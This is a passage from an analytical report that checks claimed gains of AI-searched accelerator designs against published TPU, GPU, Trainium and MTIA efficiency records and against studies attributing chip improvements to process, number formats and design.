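The design's advantage in generating later tokens is much smaller. The paper's headline figure is 1.77 times the speed per unit of area, but its own values for latency and area give 1.37. The published table seems to have swapped the figures for this design and another. Most of the 1.37 comes from the smaller die, because absolute speed rises by only 6%. Decoding depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which the sixth memory channel raises by 20%, so the extra bandwidth is enough to explain the faster decoding without a better architecture. Speed per unit of area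 also leaves out most of what the extra memory requires, because that memory sits outside the die and draws power there.

The A100 was also easy to beat on this workload. In a separate test with a simpler, faster performance model, LUMINA tried 1,000 designs, and 421 were better than the A100 on every objective. An ant-colony algorithm, which chooses designs by weighted chance, found 24. The quality of the ant-colony results differed by a factor of up to 1.82 between the best and worst runs, which is another reason to be careful with comparisons based on a few runs.

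### Whole systems and chiplets

Emani and Manjusha (2026), in *ArchAgent*, let an agent assemble a computing centre from existing chips. The agent could combine GPUs with other accelerators and choose the networks between them, within a power limit of one megawatt. They used formulas to estimate the centre's speed on six workloads: training language models, serving them, and four others that were mainly scientific computing. The baseline was a centre that used only NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

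The agent's best system was 1.93 times as fast as the baseline on a weighted average. With the same 100 evaluations, hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help, reached 1.65 times, and random search reached 1.51. More than half of the gain was therefore available without an agent. The agent's result also depends on the luck of one run, since two shorter runs averaged 1.71. With a weaker language model, the average fell to 0.87, slower than the baseline.

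One scientific benchmark improved by 4.76 times, which raises the overall average. Training improved by 1.72 times and serving by 1.67. Emani and Manjusha say they restricted the main comparison to one hardware generation, but also write that the designs benefit from the B200, the successor to the H100. Part of the 1.93-times gain therefore comes from the search selecting a newer chip, and the paper does not report the rest separately.

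Chiplets, small dies that designers combine in one package, create an especially large design space because each one can have its own configuration. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, use three agents that read the simulator's detailed reports, find the layers that slow the network down and propose changes. All designs are on a 12 nm process. The score to minimise is

latency × energy × cost,

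with a penalty for missing the target speed. After 100 rounds, the scores of the best rival method were 4.8 times as high as Beacon's for a small accelerator, 4.4 times for a medium one and 1.3 times for a large one.

The score multiplies latency, energy and cost, so these factors overstate the improvement in each. Improving all three by about 1.7 times would lower the score by a factor of 4.8. For the large accelerator, the equivalent improvement is only 10% in each. The rival methods may also have had less freedom. They moved one kind of parameter at a time to a neighbouring value, while Beacon had a tool that could set several parameters directly, which is an advantage when there are only 100 rounds. Li, Zhu and colleagues include no human-designed chip, so their gains cannot be compared with those of a new chip generation.

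*Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (He, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tool matched or beat rival searches in 74% of prefill settings and 87.5% of decode settings, with about half as many simulations. This makes designing a chip less work, but it may not make the chip itself better.

### Redwood: a projection from a prototype

In August 2026 Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, presented Redwood, an accelerator for running language models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI system then did more than choose parameters, producing the RTL, tests, firmware and drivers in less than two weeks. A small version runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reprogram. The analyst Jon Peddie (2026) describes the project in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* as a prototype and a projection.

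Architect Labs claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The Russian article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) gives the underlying figures for the language model Qwen3 0.6B.

| | Clock (MHz) | Tokens per second | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood on the FPGA | 250 | 12.1 | – |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 1,020 | 28 | 2.59 |
| Redwood projected to 8 nm | – | 49 | 1.335 |

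The working prototype is less than half as fast as the Jetson. The projected chip is 1.75 times as fast and uses 1.94 times less power, for a 3.4-fold gain in speed per watt. The projected speed appears to come from scaling the clock, since 12.1 × 1,020/250 is 49. That scaling holds only if everything else speeds up in proportion, including the memory, and a higher processor clock does not make DRAM faster. At 49 tokens per second and one byte per weight, the chip would have to read about 29 GB of weights every second. The power figure is also an estimate, and the company still has to complete the physical design and have the chip made.

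The baseline will soon be out of date as well. R&D World reports that NVIDIA plans to release the Jetson Orin Nano 2 in the first half of 2027, and that it will use 40% less power than the current Super version at the same performance. If both companies' figures hold, and the Jetson that Architect Labs measured was as efficient as the Super, Redwood's advantage would shrink from 3.4 times to about 2 times before Redwood reached the market.

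The short design time may matter more than the efficiency claim. Architect Labs states that it can put a changed specification on the FPGA within 48 hours, and a team that can repeat a design step this quickly could turn one gain into a series. The company also ran Qwen3 on Redwood and used the model to look for improvements to Redwood's own operations. The search found several, and Architect Labs calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* points out that the experiment was much narrower than that term usually implies.

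### Frostbite and overfitting to a benchmark

In September 2026 Architect Labs presented Frostbite, a general-purpose processor (CPU). Its agents tuned the design on 10 programs, and the company kept 15 others aside until the final evaluation. A CPU is only an analogy for an AI accelerator, but most accelerator studies do not include this kind of held-out test. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports gains in performance per watt over a conventional CPU core of 6.02 times on the tuning programs, 3.83 times on the held-out programs and 4.59 times on all 25.

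Agents proposed 58 changes to the design and kept 37. A change that improves the score on ten programs may help programs in general, or it may only suit a peculiarity of those ten, such as the size of their data. Both kinds of change raise the score, so a long search accumulates both. Only the general improvements carry over to new programs, so the gain there is smaller. This is overfitting, and it works the same way in processor design as in statistical models.

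The held-out gain is 36% lower than the gain on the tuning programs. Overfitting may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups may also differ in how well they suit Frostbite, which works best on programs with many independent operations. Gains in the held-out group range from 1.15 times for a recursive Fibonacci calculation to 23.12 times for a two-dimensional convolution. Without the convolution, the group's average falls from 3.83 to about 3.4. Comparing the design before and after tuning on both groups would be a better test for overfitting.

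The baseline is a small core that runs instructions in their original order. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* gives the core's area as 0.895 mm² and the Frostbite cluster's as 0.792 mm² on the same 7 nm process, so they are similar in size. But Architect Labs does not name the core, citing legal reasons, and has not yet published comparisons with larger CPUs that reorder instructions to run faster. The figures come from a simulated layout. Frostbite's clock speed fell from 800 MHz at an earlier design stage to 500 MHz in the final layout, which shows how much an estimate can change even before manufacturing.

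Few studies of AI accelerators report results on held-out workloads. AutoTuring, LUMINA and Beacon all scored their designs on the same workloads used to tune them. PRIME is an exception. Its designs for unseen networks were 1.26 times as fast as those from simulator-driven searches.

### Do gains shrink with stronger baselines and broader workloads?

| Study | Baseline | Same process? | Workloads | Gain | Evidence |
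|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Another search method | Same simulator | Several networks | Up to 1.25× speed | Simulation |
| PRIME | EdgeTPU | Same simulator | Nine networks, one design each | 2.69× lower latency | Simulation |
| AutoTuring | A100 | No | Nine matrix multiplications | 1.28× speed | Simulation |
| AutoTuring | H200 | Yes | Nine matrix multiplications | 1.06× speed | Simulation |
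| LUMINA | A100 | Same area model | GPT-3 inference | 1.37× to 1.81× speed per area | Simulation |
| ArchAgent | System of H100s | No, newer chips allowed | Six AI and scientific workloads | 1.93× speed at equal power | Formulas |
| Beacon | Best rival search | Yes | Three language models, one design each | 1.3× to 4.8× lower combined score | Simulation |
| Redwood | Jetson Orin Nano | Same class | One language model | 3.4× performance per watt | Projection from FPGA |
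| Frostbite, tuned | Unnamed CPU core | Yes | 10 programs | 6.02× performance per watt | Simulated layout |
| Frostbite, held out | Unnamed CPU core | Yes | 15 programs | 3.83× performance per watt | Simulated layout |

The rows can't be ranked because their gains are in different units, such as speed per area and performance per watt. Comparisons within a study are more informative because they use the same simulator and measure.

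As expected, these results mostly show smaller gains against stronger baselines. AutoTuring's best design leads the A100 by 28% but the H200 by only 6%, although some of that drop comes from the H200's newer process and faster memory. PRIME's gain falls from 2.69 to 1.85 times on the networks for which engineers had optimised the baseline. Gains also shrink when a design has to serve a wider range of workloads. FAST lost about 15% when one design had to serve five networks, and Frostbite lost about a third of its gain on programs outside the tuning set.

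But the gains do not always disappear. FAST still more than doubled Perf/TDP on the two text-recognition networks that suited TPUs, though its baseline, TPU v3, was several years old by then. The H200 comparison has the smallest gain in the table, and it is the only one that compares a searched design for a single datacentre chip with a commercial one on the same process and with the same memory bandwidth.

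## Published records of TPU, GPU and custom-chip generations

How impressive a searched design is depends partly on how much the maker's next generation improved on the same baseline. Google has published a consistent record for five generations of its training TPUs, and specifications from NVIDIA, Amazon and Meta allow shorter comparisons. Most of these figures come from the makers and are based on peak speed and rated power, so the few measurements on real workloads are an important check.

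### TPU v2 to Ironwood

Jouppi and colleagues divide the peak speed of a whole TPU supercomputer, or pod, by its rated power. The first three columns below come from their paper, and the last two are calculated from those three.

| TPU | Year | Peak speed per rated watt (v2 = 1) | Gain over predecessor | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 1 | – | – |
| v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 1.8× | 80% |
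| v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 2.7× | 40% |
| v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 1.06× | 3% |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 29.3 | 5.6× | 137% |

A 29.3-fold gain over eight years is about 52.5% a year, but the gains between generations were very uneven. TPU v5p gained only 6% over v4, and Ironwood then gained more than fivefold. If the series had ended with v5p, the average would have been 32% a year.

The annual rates for single steps also depend on the dates used for each chip. The table lists TPU v4 under 2021, but Google had the chip in production in 2020. With that date, the gain from v3 to v4 would be 65% a year instead of 40%. Ironwood's figure counts 8-bit operations, which TPU v2 did not support. In 16-bit operations, the gain from TPU v2 to Ironwood is about 14.6 times over eight years, or 40% a year.

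TPU v5p looks better on other measures, with three times the HBM capacity of v4, 2.3 times the HBM bandwidth and four times the on-chip vector memory. Jouppi and colleagues also list each pod's relative power and number of chips, from which one can estimate memory bandwidth per rated watt. This estimate fell slightly from v2 to v3 and then rose about 1.5-fold in each of the next three steps, including the one to v5p. Over the eight years it roughly tripled, which is 15% a year. A program limited by HBM bandwidth, as decoding often is, would therefore have gained much less from these generations than the 29.3-fold figure.

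Speed per chip rose about 100-fold over the same period, partly because each chip's rated power rose about 3.4-fold. The 100-fold figure is useful for estimating how much computation a given number of chips can do, but it overstates the gain in efficiency.

The series leaves out Google's inference chips. One of them, Trillium, is 67% more energy-efficient than its predecessor, TPU v5e, according to Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*.

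### TPU 8t and 8i, and the effect of a new number format

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, claims in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both deliver up to twice Ironwood's performance per watt. If peak speed per rated watt doubled, the series would reach 58.6 in 2026, and its average growth rate would rise to 57% a year.

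Vahdat expected both chips to be generally available in 2026. In mid-November Google Cloud still marked them "Coming soon", while it offered Ironwood to all customers. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* (12 November) gives the same status for both chips and for two newly announced variants. Cloud customers therefore can't yet check the claimed gain.

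The specifications in Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, show how much depends on the number format.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 4,614 (FP8) | 12,600 (FP4) | 10,100 (FP4) |
| HBM bandwidth (GB per second) | 7,300 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip vector memory (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |

TPU 8t has 2.7 times Ironwood's peak speed, but this compares 4-bit operations on TPU 8t with 8-bit operations on Ironwood. Gupta and Mugazambi state that the 4-bit format doubles the throughput of the matrix units. At 8 bits, TPU 8t would then reach about 6,300 trillion operations per second, or 1.4 times Ironwood's peak. TPU 8t's HBM bandwidth is 11% lower than Ironwood's, although 4-bit weights halve the data to read.

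The efficiency claim seems to depend on the new format too. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) summarises a Google conference talk and links the twofold gain to mixed-precision training, which uses 4-bit arithmetic for some steps and wider formats for steps that need more precision. A customer whose model needs 8-bit arithmetic throughout would probably get less than a twofold gain.

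Google also reports gains in performance per dollar. Gupta and Mugazambi claim up to 2.7 times Ironwood's performance per dollar for TPU 8t in training, and up to 1.8 times for TPU 8i in inference. These figures depend on prices as well as hardware, so they don't belong in a series on energy efficiency.

### NVIDIA from A100 to Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's data sheets allow a similar calculation for its datacentre GPUs. For each standard eight-GPU server, the table uses the GPU version with the highest rated power. The peak speeds do not assume a pattern of zeros in the matrices. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation and the B200 to Blackwell.

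| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of announcement | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Rated power (W) | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| 16-bit speed per rated watt | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 |
| Peak speed in the smallest floating-point format | 312 (16-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 9,000 (4-bit) |
| The same per rated watt | 0.78 | 2.83 | 9.0 |

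In 16-bit operations, speed per rated watt rose 1.8-fold from A100 to H100 and 1.6-fold from H100 to B200. The total gain is 2.9-fold in four years, or 30% a year. Using each chip's smallest number format and the same power ratings, the gain is 11.5-fold, or 84% a year.

Memory bandwidth per rated watt also improved more slowly for these GPUs. It fell by about 6% from A100 to H100, because power rose faster than bandwidth, then rose by two thirds from H100 to B200. Growth over the four years averaged about 12% a year, close to the 15% for TPUs.

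Tom's Hardware gives NVIDIA's ratings for Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, as 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, 5.6 times B200's figure, and 22 TB per second of memory bandwidth, 2.75 times B200's. Both chips support 4-bit arithmetic, so a change of number format does not inflate this gain as it did the previous two. If Rubin drew twice as much power as B200, it would do 2.8 times as many 4-bit operations per watt and have 1.4 times the memory bandwidth per watt.

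What counts as one GPU also changed, from one compute die in the H100 to two in a single package in the B200. Peak 16-bit speed rose 2.3-fold per GPU but only 14% per die, so most of the gain came from doubling the silicon. Joining two dies in one package does let data move between them faster and with less energy than between separate packages.

Google's TPU 8i Max, one of the variants announced in November 2026, puts two TPU 8i chips in one package. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports Google's claim that it has double the compute and memory of TPU 8i and fits twice the silicon into the same rack space. That would help a company short of floor space, but the doubled specifications don't show whether the TPU 8i Max is more efficient, because that depends on the package's power.

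### Amazon's Trainium and Meta's MTIA

When Amazon launched its Trainium3 accelerator in December 2025, it claimed 4.4 times the performance and four times the performance per watt of Trainium2. Both figures compare complete systems, called UltraServers, which hold up to 144 Trainium3 chips or 64 Trainium2 chips. Amazon's figures for peak 8-bit performance per chip rose from about 1,300 to 2,520 trillion operations per second, a factor of 1.9. The rest of the 4.4-fold gain comes from using 2.25 times as many chips.

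Adding chips does not by itself improve performance per watt, since each one also draws power. For peak efficiency to rise fourfold while peak speed per chip rises 1.9-fold, each chip would have to draw about half as much power as before. That is unlikely, so the claimed fourfold gain is probably in delivered performance on particular models. Better links between chips and better software can raise delivered performance without changing the peak, but such a figure is not comparable with the TPU series.

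Meta's accelerator for recommendation models, MTIA, shows the opposite discrepancy. According to Meta, the first version does 102 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second at a rated 25 watts, and the second, from 2024, does 354 trillion at 90 watts. Peak speed per rated watt therefore fell by about 4%. Yet Meta reported that the second chip ran four of the company's main models three times as fast as the first, on average, and that a complete system delivered 1.5 times the performance per watt.

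Meta doubled the shared on-chip memory to 256 MB in the second MTIA. Recommendation models look up many small pieces of data, and memory access often limits their speed, so they can benefit from more on-chip memory even when peak speed per watt stays the same. A search that maximised only peak speed per watt would have selected the first MTIA over the second.

### Measurements across Google's fleet

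Google has also measured its training TPUs in service. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, calculate the emissions per operation that the chips actually perform, using a month of power readings from Google's whole TPU fleet. They include the host computers and the electricity for cooling. Jouppi and colleagues give the relation to efficiency:

operational emissions per operation = emissions per unit of electricity / measured performance per watt.

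Huang and Patterson apply the same average emissions factor to all the chips, so the ratio of emissions between two generations equals the ratio of energy used per operation. Without credit for clean-energy purchases, operational emissions are 793 grams of CO2 equivalent per 10^18 operations for TPU v4, 712 for v5p and 195 for Ironwood. Measured performance per watt therefore rose 1.11-fold from v4 to v5p and 3.65-fold from v5p to Ironwood.

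The fleet data confirm that v5p was a small step in efficiency and Ironwood a large one. But the Ironwood gain is well below the 5.6 times in the peak series, partly because of the number format. Huang and Patterson compare the speeds that the deployed chips achieve in 16-bit terms and find a fivefold rise from v5p to Ironwood, which matches the rise in 16-bit peak speed. The 16-bit peak speed per rated watt improved only 2.8-fold, which is less than the measured efficiency gain.

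The difference is due to power. If speed rose fivefold and efficiency rose 3.65-fold, then power per chip, including each chip's share of host and cooling power, rose about 1.4-fold. Ironwood's rated power, however, is about 1.8 times v5p's. Chips in service usually draw less than their rated power, and the host's power need not grow with the accelerator's, so Perf/TDP can understate an improvement as well as overstate it.

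These results don't isolate the hardware completely. Google may give its newest chips different work from its older ones, and how busy a chip is also affects the results greatly. From October 2024 to January 2026, total emissions per operation, including those from manufacturing, fell by 43% on TPU v5e. Huang and Patterson attribute this to a 72% rise in average utilisation. The same chip did about 1.75 times as much computation per gram of emissions, a change nearly as large as the paper gain from TPU v2 to v3. The comparison between v5p and Ironwood avoids part of this problem because both chips' data come from January 2026, when the older chip also benefited from current software.

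### InferenceX, MLPerf and the choice of operating point

Outside measurements of TPUs are recent. In September 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood on its InferenceX benchmark. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares Ironwood with NVIDIA's B200 and its successor, the B300, all running the language model Qwen3.5 397B in 8-bit format. Each request has about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

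When every user receives 20 tokens per second, Ironwood processes 9,364 tokens per second per chip, about 5% more than B200 (8,903) and B300 (8,925). It processes 50% more tokens per dollar than B200 and 96% more than B300. Most of that cost advantage comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate of what each chip costs to own and run. Together, the 5% speed lead and the 50% lead in tokens per dollar imply that Ironwood costs about 30% less per hour than B200.

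The headline advantage of up to 50% applies to this operating point. At 100 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood costs $0.181 per million tokens and B200 costs $0.222, so Ironwood delivers 23% more tokens per dollar. For a median response time of around 30 seconds, B200 is cheaper. Ironwood is slower per chip than the NVIDIA GPUs across most of the range, and NVIDIA also keeps its lead when its chips use 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. Each company could therefore publish an accurate comparison that favors its own chip.

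InferenceX does not report these results per watt, so they can't confirm the efficiency series. They do show that a new chip model doesn't speed up every program much, since B300 is only 0.2% faster than B200 at the first operating point. B300 mainly improves 4-bit speed and memory capacity, which may not help in this 8-bit test.

Ibarra and colleagues also explain why some models cannot use Ironwood's full peak speed. Its matrix arrays are 256 cells wide, and v5p's are 128. Part of the attention calculation in Meta's Llama 3 8B uses matrices with a dimension of 128, which can fill at most half of the larger array. For these operations, Ironwood's gain over v5p in 16-bit peak speed is at most 2.5-fold instead of fivefold. FAST addressed the same mismatch by replacing TPU v3's large arrays with small ones.

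MLPerf, the industry benchmark, can measure efficiency more directly. Companies that enter its power category meter the electricity the complete system uses while running the benchmark, so the result includes processors, memory, fans and losses in the power supply. The power category is optional and most entries contain only speeds, so MLPerf has no continuous record of performance per watt for the GPUs above.

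Speed results still give a rough check when divided by rated power. In 2024 NVIDIA reported that B200 was up to four times as fast as H100 on MLPerf's test with Llama 2 70B. B200's rated power is 1.43 times as high, so it was up to about 2.8 times as fast per rated watt. Peak speeds per watt would predict a gain of 1.6 times in 16-bit format and 3.2 times in each chip's smallest format. B200 ran the test in 4-bit format, so the larger gain was available to customers whose models stay accurate at 4 bits.

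### The yearly trend

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improves by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years. The estimate covers chips from several makers, so a single large improvement, such as Ironwood's, affects it less than it affects the trend for TPUs alone.

| Series | Measure | Period | Annual rate |
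|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 to Ironwood | Peak per rated watt, 8-bit for Ironwood | 2017–2025 | 52.5% |
| TPU v2 to Ironwood | Peak per rated watt, 16-bit | 2017–2025 | 40% |
| TPU v4 to Ironwood | Measured in Google's fleet | 2021–2025 | 42% |
| A100 to B200 | Peak per rated watt, smallest format | 2020–2024 | 84% |
| A100 to B200 | Peak per rated watt, 16-bit | 2020–2024 | 30% |
| Leading AI hardware | Epoch AI's estimate | Long-run trend | 40% |

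With the number format held constant, the rates are between 30% and 40% a year, and the fleet measurement is just above that range. About 40% a year is therefore a reasonable standard for judging searched designs, and it doubles efficiency in about two years. The higher rates are also valid, since users do benefit from smaller formats, but the industry can't keep halving the number of bits indefinitely, so much of the gain from moving from 16 to 4 bits will not recur.

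### Latency

A chip's latency depends on the model, the batch size and the number of chips that share the work, so data sheets do not list it. Memory specifications allow a rough comparison. If a dense language model and its users' cached data fill the HBM, the chip has to read nearly all of that memory to generate one token for every user. The shortest possible time per token is then HBM capacity divided by HBM bandwidth.

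By this formula, TPU v2 takes 25 milliseconds to read its full memory, v3 takes 38, v4 29, v5p 37, Ironwood 28 and TPU 8i about 33. Peak speed rose 100-fold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, but the read time didn't fall because memory capacity grew as fast as bandwidth. A model of fixed size still runs faster on a newer chip because it takes up a smaller share of the memory. Chipmakers and their customers have used much of the added bandwidth to serve larger models and more users.

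Spreading a model over more chips shortens the reading time, but the chips then have to exchange results for every token, so network delay matters more. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) quotes Vahdat as saying that Google's usual way of connecting TPUs was good for throughput and bandwidth, but not for latency. That network is a 3D torus, a grid in which each chip links to six neighbours and the ends of each row join up.

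In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, a message travels at most halfway round each ring, which gives

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 steps

between the two most distant chips. TPU 8i uses a different network, called Boardfly, with more direct links between distant groups of chips. Gupta and Mugazambi state that it cuts the longest path to seven steps and improves latency by up to 50% on workloads with heavy communication.

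They also claim a fivefold cut in the on-chip latency of collectives, the operations that combine partial results from several cores or chips. A new unit near the network links handles these operations. This latency is only part of the time a response takes, so the whole response speeds up by less than fivefold.

Latency can also improve without a new accelerator. TPU 8tx, the other variant announced in November, has the same silicon as TPU 8t but uses the Boardfly network. Google claims this gives it up to two times lower latency than TPU 8t, according to Kumari's *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips*.

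The chips also rank differently on throughput and latency in the InferenceX measurements. At the operating point where B300 and B200 have nearly the same throughput, the average time to the first token is 2.40 seconds on B300 and 3.75 seconds on B200. Ironwood has the highest throughput of the three but also the longest average time to the first token, at 5.41 seconds.

Software changes can matter even more. Ibarra and colleagues describe a new layout for the cached data in Ironwood's memory that removed wasted space and doubled the cache's usable capacity. With 128 requests in progress, throughput rose by 16.5% and the median time to the first token fell by 95%, a 20-fold improvement on the same chip. Latency fell this much because the baseline was running out of memory and requests had to queue for it.

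## Attribution studies: process, packaging, number formats and design

Chip efficiency grows about 40% a year for several reasons, including finer manufacturing processes, better memory and packaging, and better design. If peak speed is measured in each chip's smallest number format, the growth rate also includes gains from smaller formats. Automated search mainly replaces design work. FAST simulated its designs and TPU v3 on the same manufacturing process, so its gain is best compared with only the part of the gain from TPU v3 to v4 that came from engineers' design work.

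Google has published a rough breakdown of that gain, and NVIDIA's chief scientist has broken down a decade of GPU progress. Other researchers have estimated how much of a chip's improvement comes from its transistors alone. These estimates differ widely, partly because they assign the same improvement to different categories.

### TPU v4: 40% technology, the rest design

In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) compared that chip with TPU v3 on Google's production programs. TPU v4 was 2.1 times as fast, and the average power of the processor and its HBM fell from 220 to 170 watts, so performance per watt rose 2.7-fold. They attribute about 40% of this improvement to technology, presumably the move from a 16 nm to a 7 nm process, and the rest to design. They do not explain how they calculated the 40%, which can be interpreted in two ways.

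Gains from different causes multiply, so one way to divide the 2.7-fold gain is to split its logarithm, with 40% going to technology and 60% to design. Technology then contributes a factor of 1.5 (2.7^0.4) and design a factor of 1.8 (2.7^0.6).

The other reading is that the new process accounts for 40% of the increase itself. Efficiency rose from 1 to 2.7, an increase of 1.7, and 40% of that is 0.68. The new process would therefore take TPU v3 from 1 to 1.68, and better design would take it from there to 2.7, a factor of 1.6. The design factor would be 2.0 if the design changes were applied first, but 1.6 is the relevant figure because a same-process comparison puts both designs on the newer process.

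General estimates of transistor scaling imply a smaller gain from design. A table in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, shows power falling by a factor of 2.1 between 16 nm and 7 nm. By that estimate, design contributed a factor of only 1.3 to the 2.7-fold gain. However, a TPU also uses power for HBM and long wires, which benefit less from a new process than transistors do. Google's engineers know their own circuits, so 1.6 to 1.8 is probably closer, though they also have some interest in crediting design.

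A search like FAST could capture only part of this factor. The engineers' examples of design improvements are balancing the pipeline, so that no stage holds up the others, and clock gating, which stops the clock signal in idle circuits. Neither is in FAST's table of choices. A tool that writes or improves RTL could make these improvements, unlike a search over array and memory sizes.

TPU v4 also has a new 128 MiB on-chip memory, the same amount as in FAST-Large, which the FAST search later produced. It makes the production programs 1.2 times as fast overall and doubles the speed of one recurrent network. At the usual six transistors per bit, it needs about 6.4 billion transistors, while all of TPU v3 has 10 billion. Adding this memory was a design choice, but it would have been hard to fit on a 16 nm chip, so the benefit comes partly from design and partly from the newer process.

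### TPU v3: a generation without a new process

The step from TPU v2 to v3 avoids most of this problem because both chips appear to use a 16 nm process. *[Read Paper] A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a reader's notes on a Google paper, reports that TPU v3 has about 1.35 times the clock speed of v2 and twice as many matrix units. Peak speed therefore rose 2.7-fold, and liquid cooling let the chip use 1.6 times as much power.

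Dividing the two gives a 1.7-fold efficiency gain, close to the 1.8-fold gain in Google's published series. Engineers thus achieved about the same gain without a new process as design contributed to TPU v4. But this gain is based on peak speed, and memory bandwidth per rated watt did not improve.

### The 8-bit format in Ironwood

Counting 16-bit operations throughout the TPU series halves Ironwood's peak speed and lowers the annual growth rate from about 52% to 40%. Counting 8-bit operations raises only the last gain, from TPU v5p to Ironwood, because v5p had the same peak speed in both formats.

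The factor of two requires both new circuits and models that tolerate lower precision, so it is partly a design gain and partly a software one. FAST did not change the number format, so its results are comparable with the 16-bit series.

### Dally's thousandfold gain

Number formats account for much more of the gain in NVIDIA's GPUs. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a set of conference slides, charts the rise in a single GPU's peak inference speed from 3.94 trillion operations per second on the K20X in 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100. Dally divides this roughly thousandfold gain into four factors. The last column of the table below gives each factor's share of the logarithm of the total gain.

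| Cause | Change | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | From 32 bits to 16 and 8 | 16× | 40% |
| Complex instructions | Whole matrix operations in one instruction | 12.5× | 37% |
| Process | From 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5× | 13% |
| Sparsity | Skipping zeros in a fixed pattern | 2× | 10% |

The factor of 16 for number formats arises because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Its size therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and going from 32 bits to 8 makes it about (32/8)^2 = 16 times smaller. Energy falls by about the same factor in Dally's figures, from 3.1 picojoules for a 32-bit integer multiplication to 0.2 for an 8-bit one.

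Complex instructions save energy by spreading a fixed energy overhead over more arithmetic. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and loading its inputs takes about 30 picojoules on a 45 nm process. A single 16-bit multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies small matrices does 110 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead, which reduces the ratio to about a quarter. The total energy per unit of arithmetic falls about 16-fold. Engineers can't repeat this saving, because removing all the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by less than 1.3 times.

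The Next Platform divides the same gain differently, attributing 2.5 times to process and clock speed, 4 times to precision and 100 times to architecture. Excluding process, Dally's three factors and The Next Platform's two both multiply to 400. The Next Platform's 4 for precision reflects the reduction from 32 bits to 8, while Dally's 16 also reflects the smaller multipliers. Sources can therefore agree about the chips and still put the "architecture" share at 12.5, 25 or 100 times.

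These factors describe peak speed per chip, not performance per watt. From the A100 to the H100, peak speed in Dally's series rose 3.2-fold and rated power rose 1.75-fold, so performance per rated watt rose 1.8-fold. The sparsity factor applies only when half of the weights are zero in a regular pattern. SemiAnalysis claims that no one uses this feature. Without it, the thousandfold gain is about 500-fold.

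Software improvements can also inflate a comparison between generations. Another of Dally's slides shows the H100 running the MLPerf training benchmark up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 did in its first results. By then, better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as in those first results. If both figures refer to the same program, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as an A100 with the better software.

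### The accelerator wall

Dally credits manufacturing with little of NVIDIA's gain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for several other kinds of chip. They divide the gain of one chip over another into two factors:

reported gain = gain expected from the transistors × chip specialisation return.

The specialisation return is the part of the gain that does not come from the transistors. It includes the effects of better architecture, circuits, algorithms and software. To estimate the transistors' contribution, the two researchers built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Its inputs are a chip's process node, die size or transistor count, clock speed and TDP. They then applied the model to four kinds of chip.

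| Chips | Reported gain in speed | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips, per unit of area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoders | Up to 64× | Below 1× for the fastest |
| GPUs running games | 13× to 16× | 1.0× to 1.6× |
| FPGAs running the image classifier AlexNet | About 24× | Up to 6× |

The clearest example is Bitcoin mining, where replacing ordinary processors with dedicated chips brought an enormous gain, but those chips then improved almost entirely through newer manufacturing processes. Mining repeats one fixed calculation, so there was little left to redesign.

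Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected design returns to diminish elsewhere too, because a fixed number of transistors can carry out a given computation in only a limited number of ways. Designers can remove unneeded functions, add special circuits or run more of the work in parallel. Parallelism contributed most to speed in their simulations of accelerators for 16 applications, but each parallel unit needs its own transistors, so a gain that looks like better design may depend on a finer manufacturing process.

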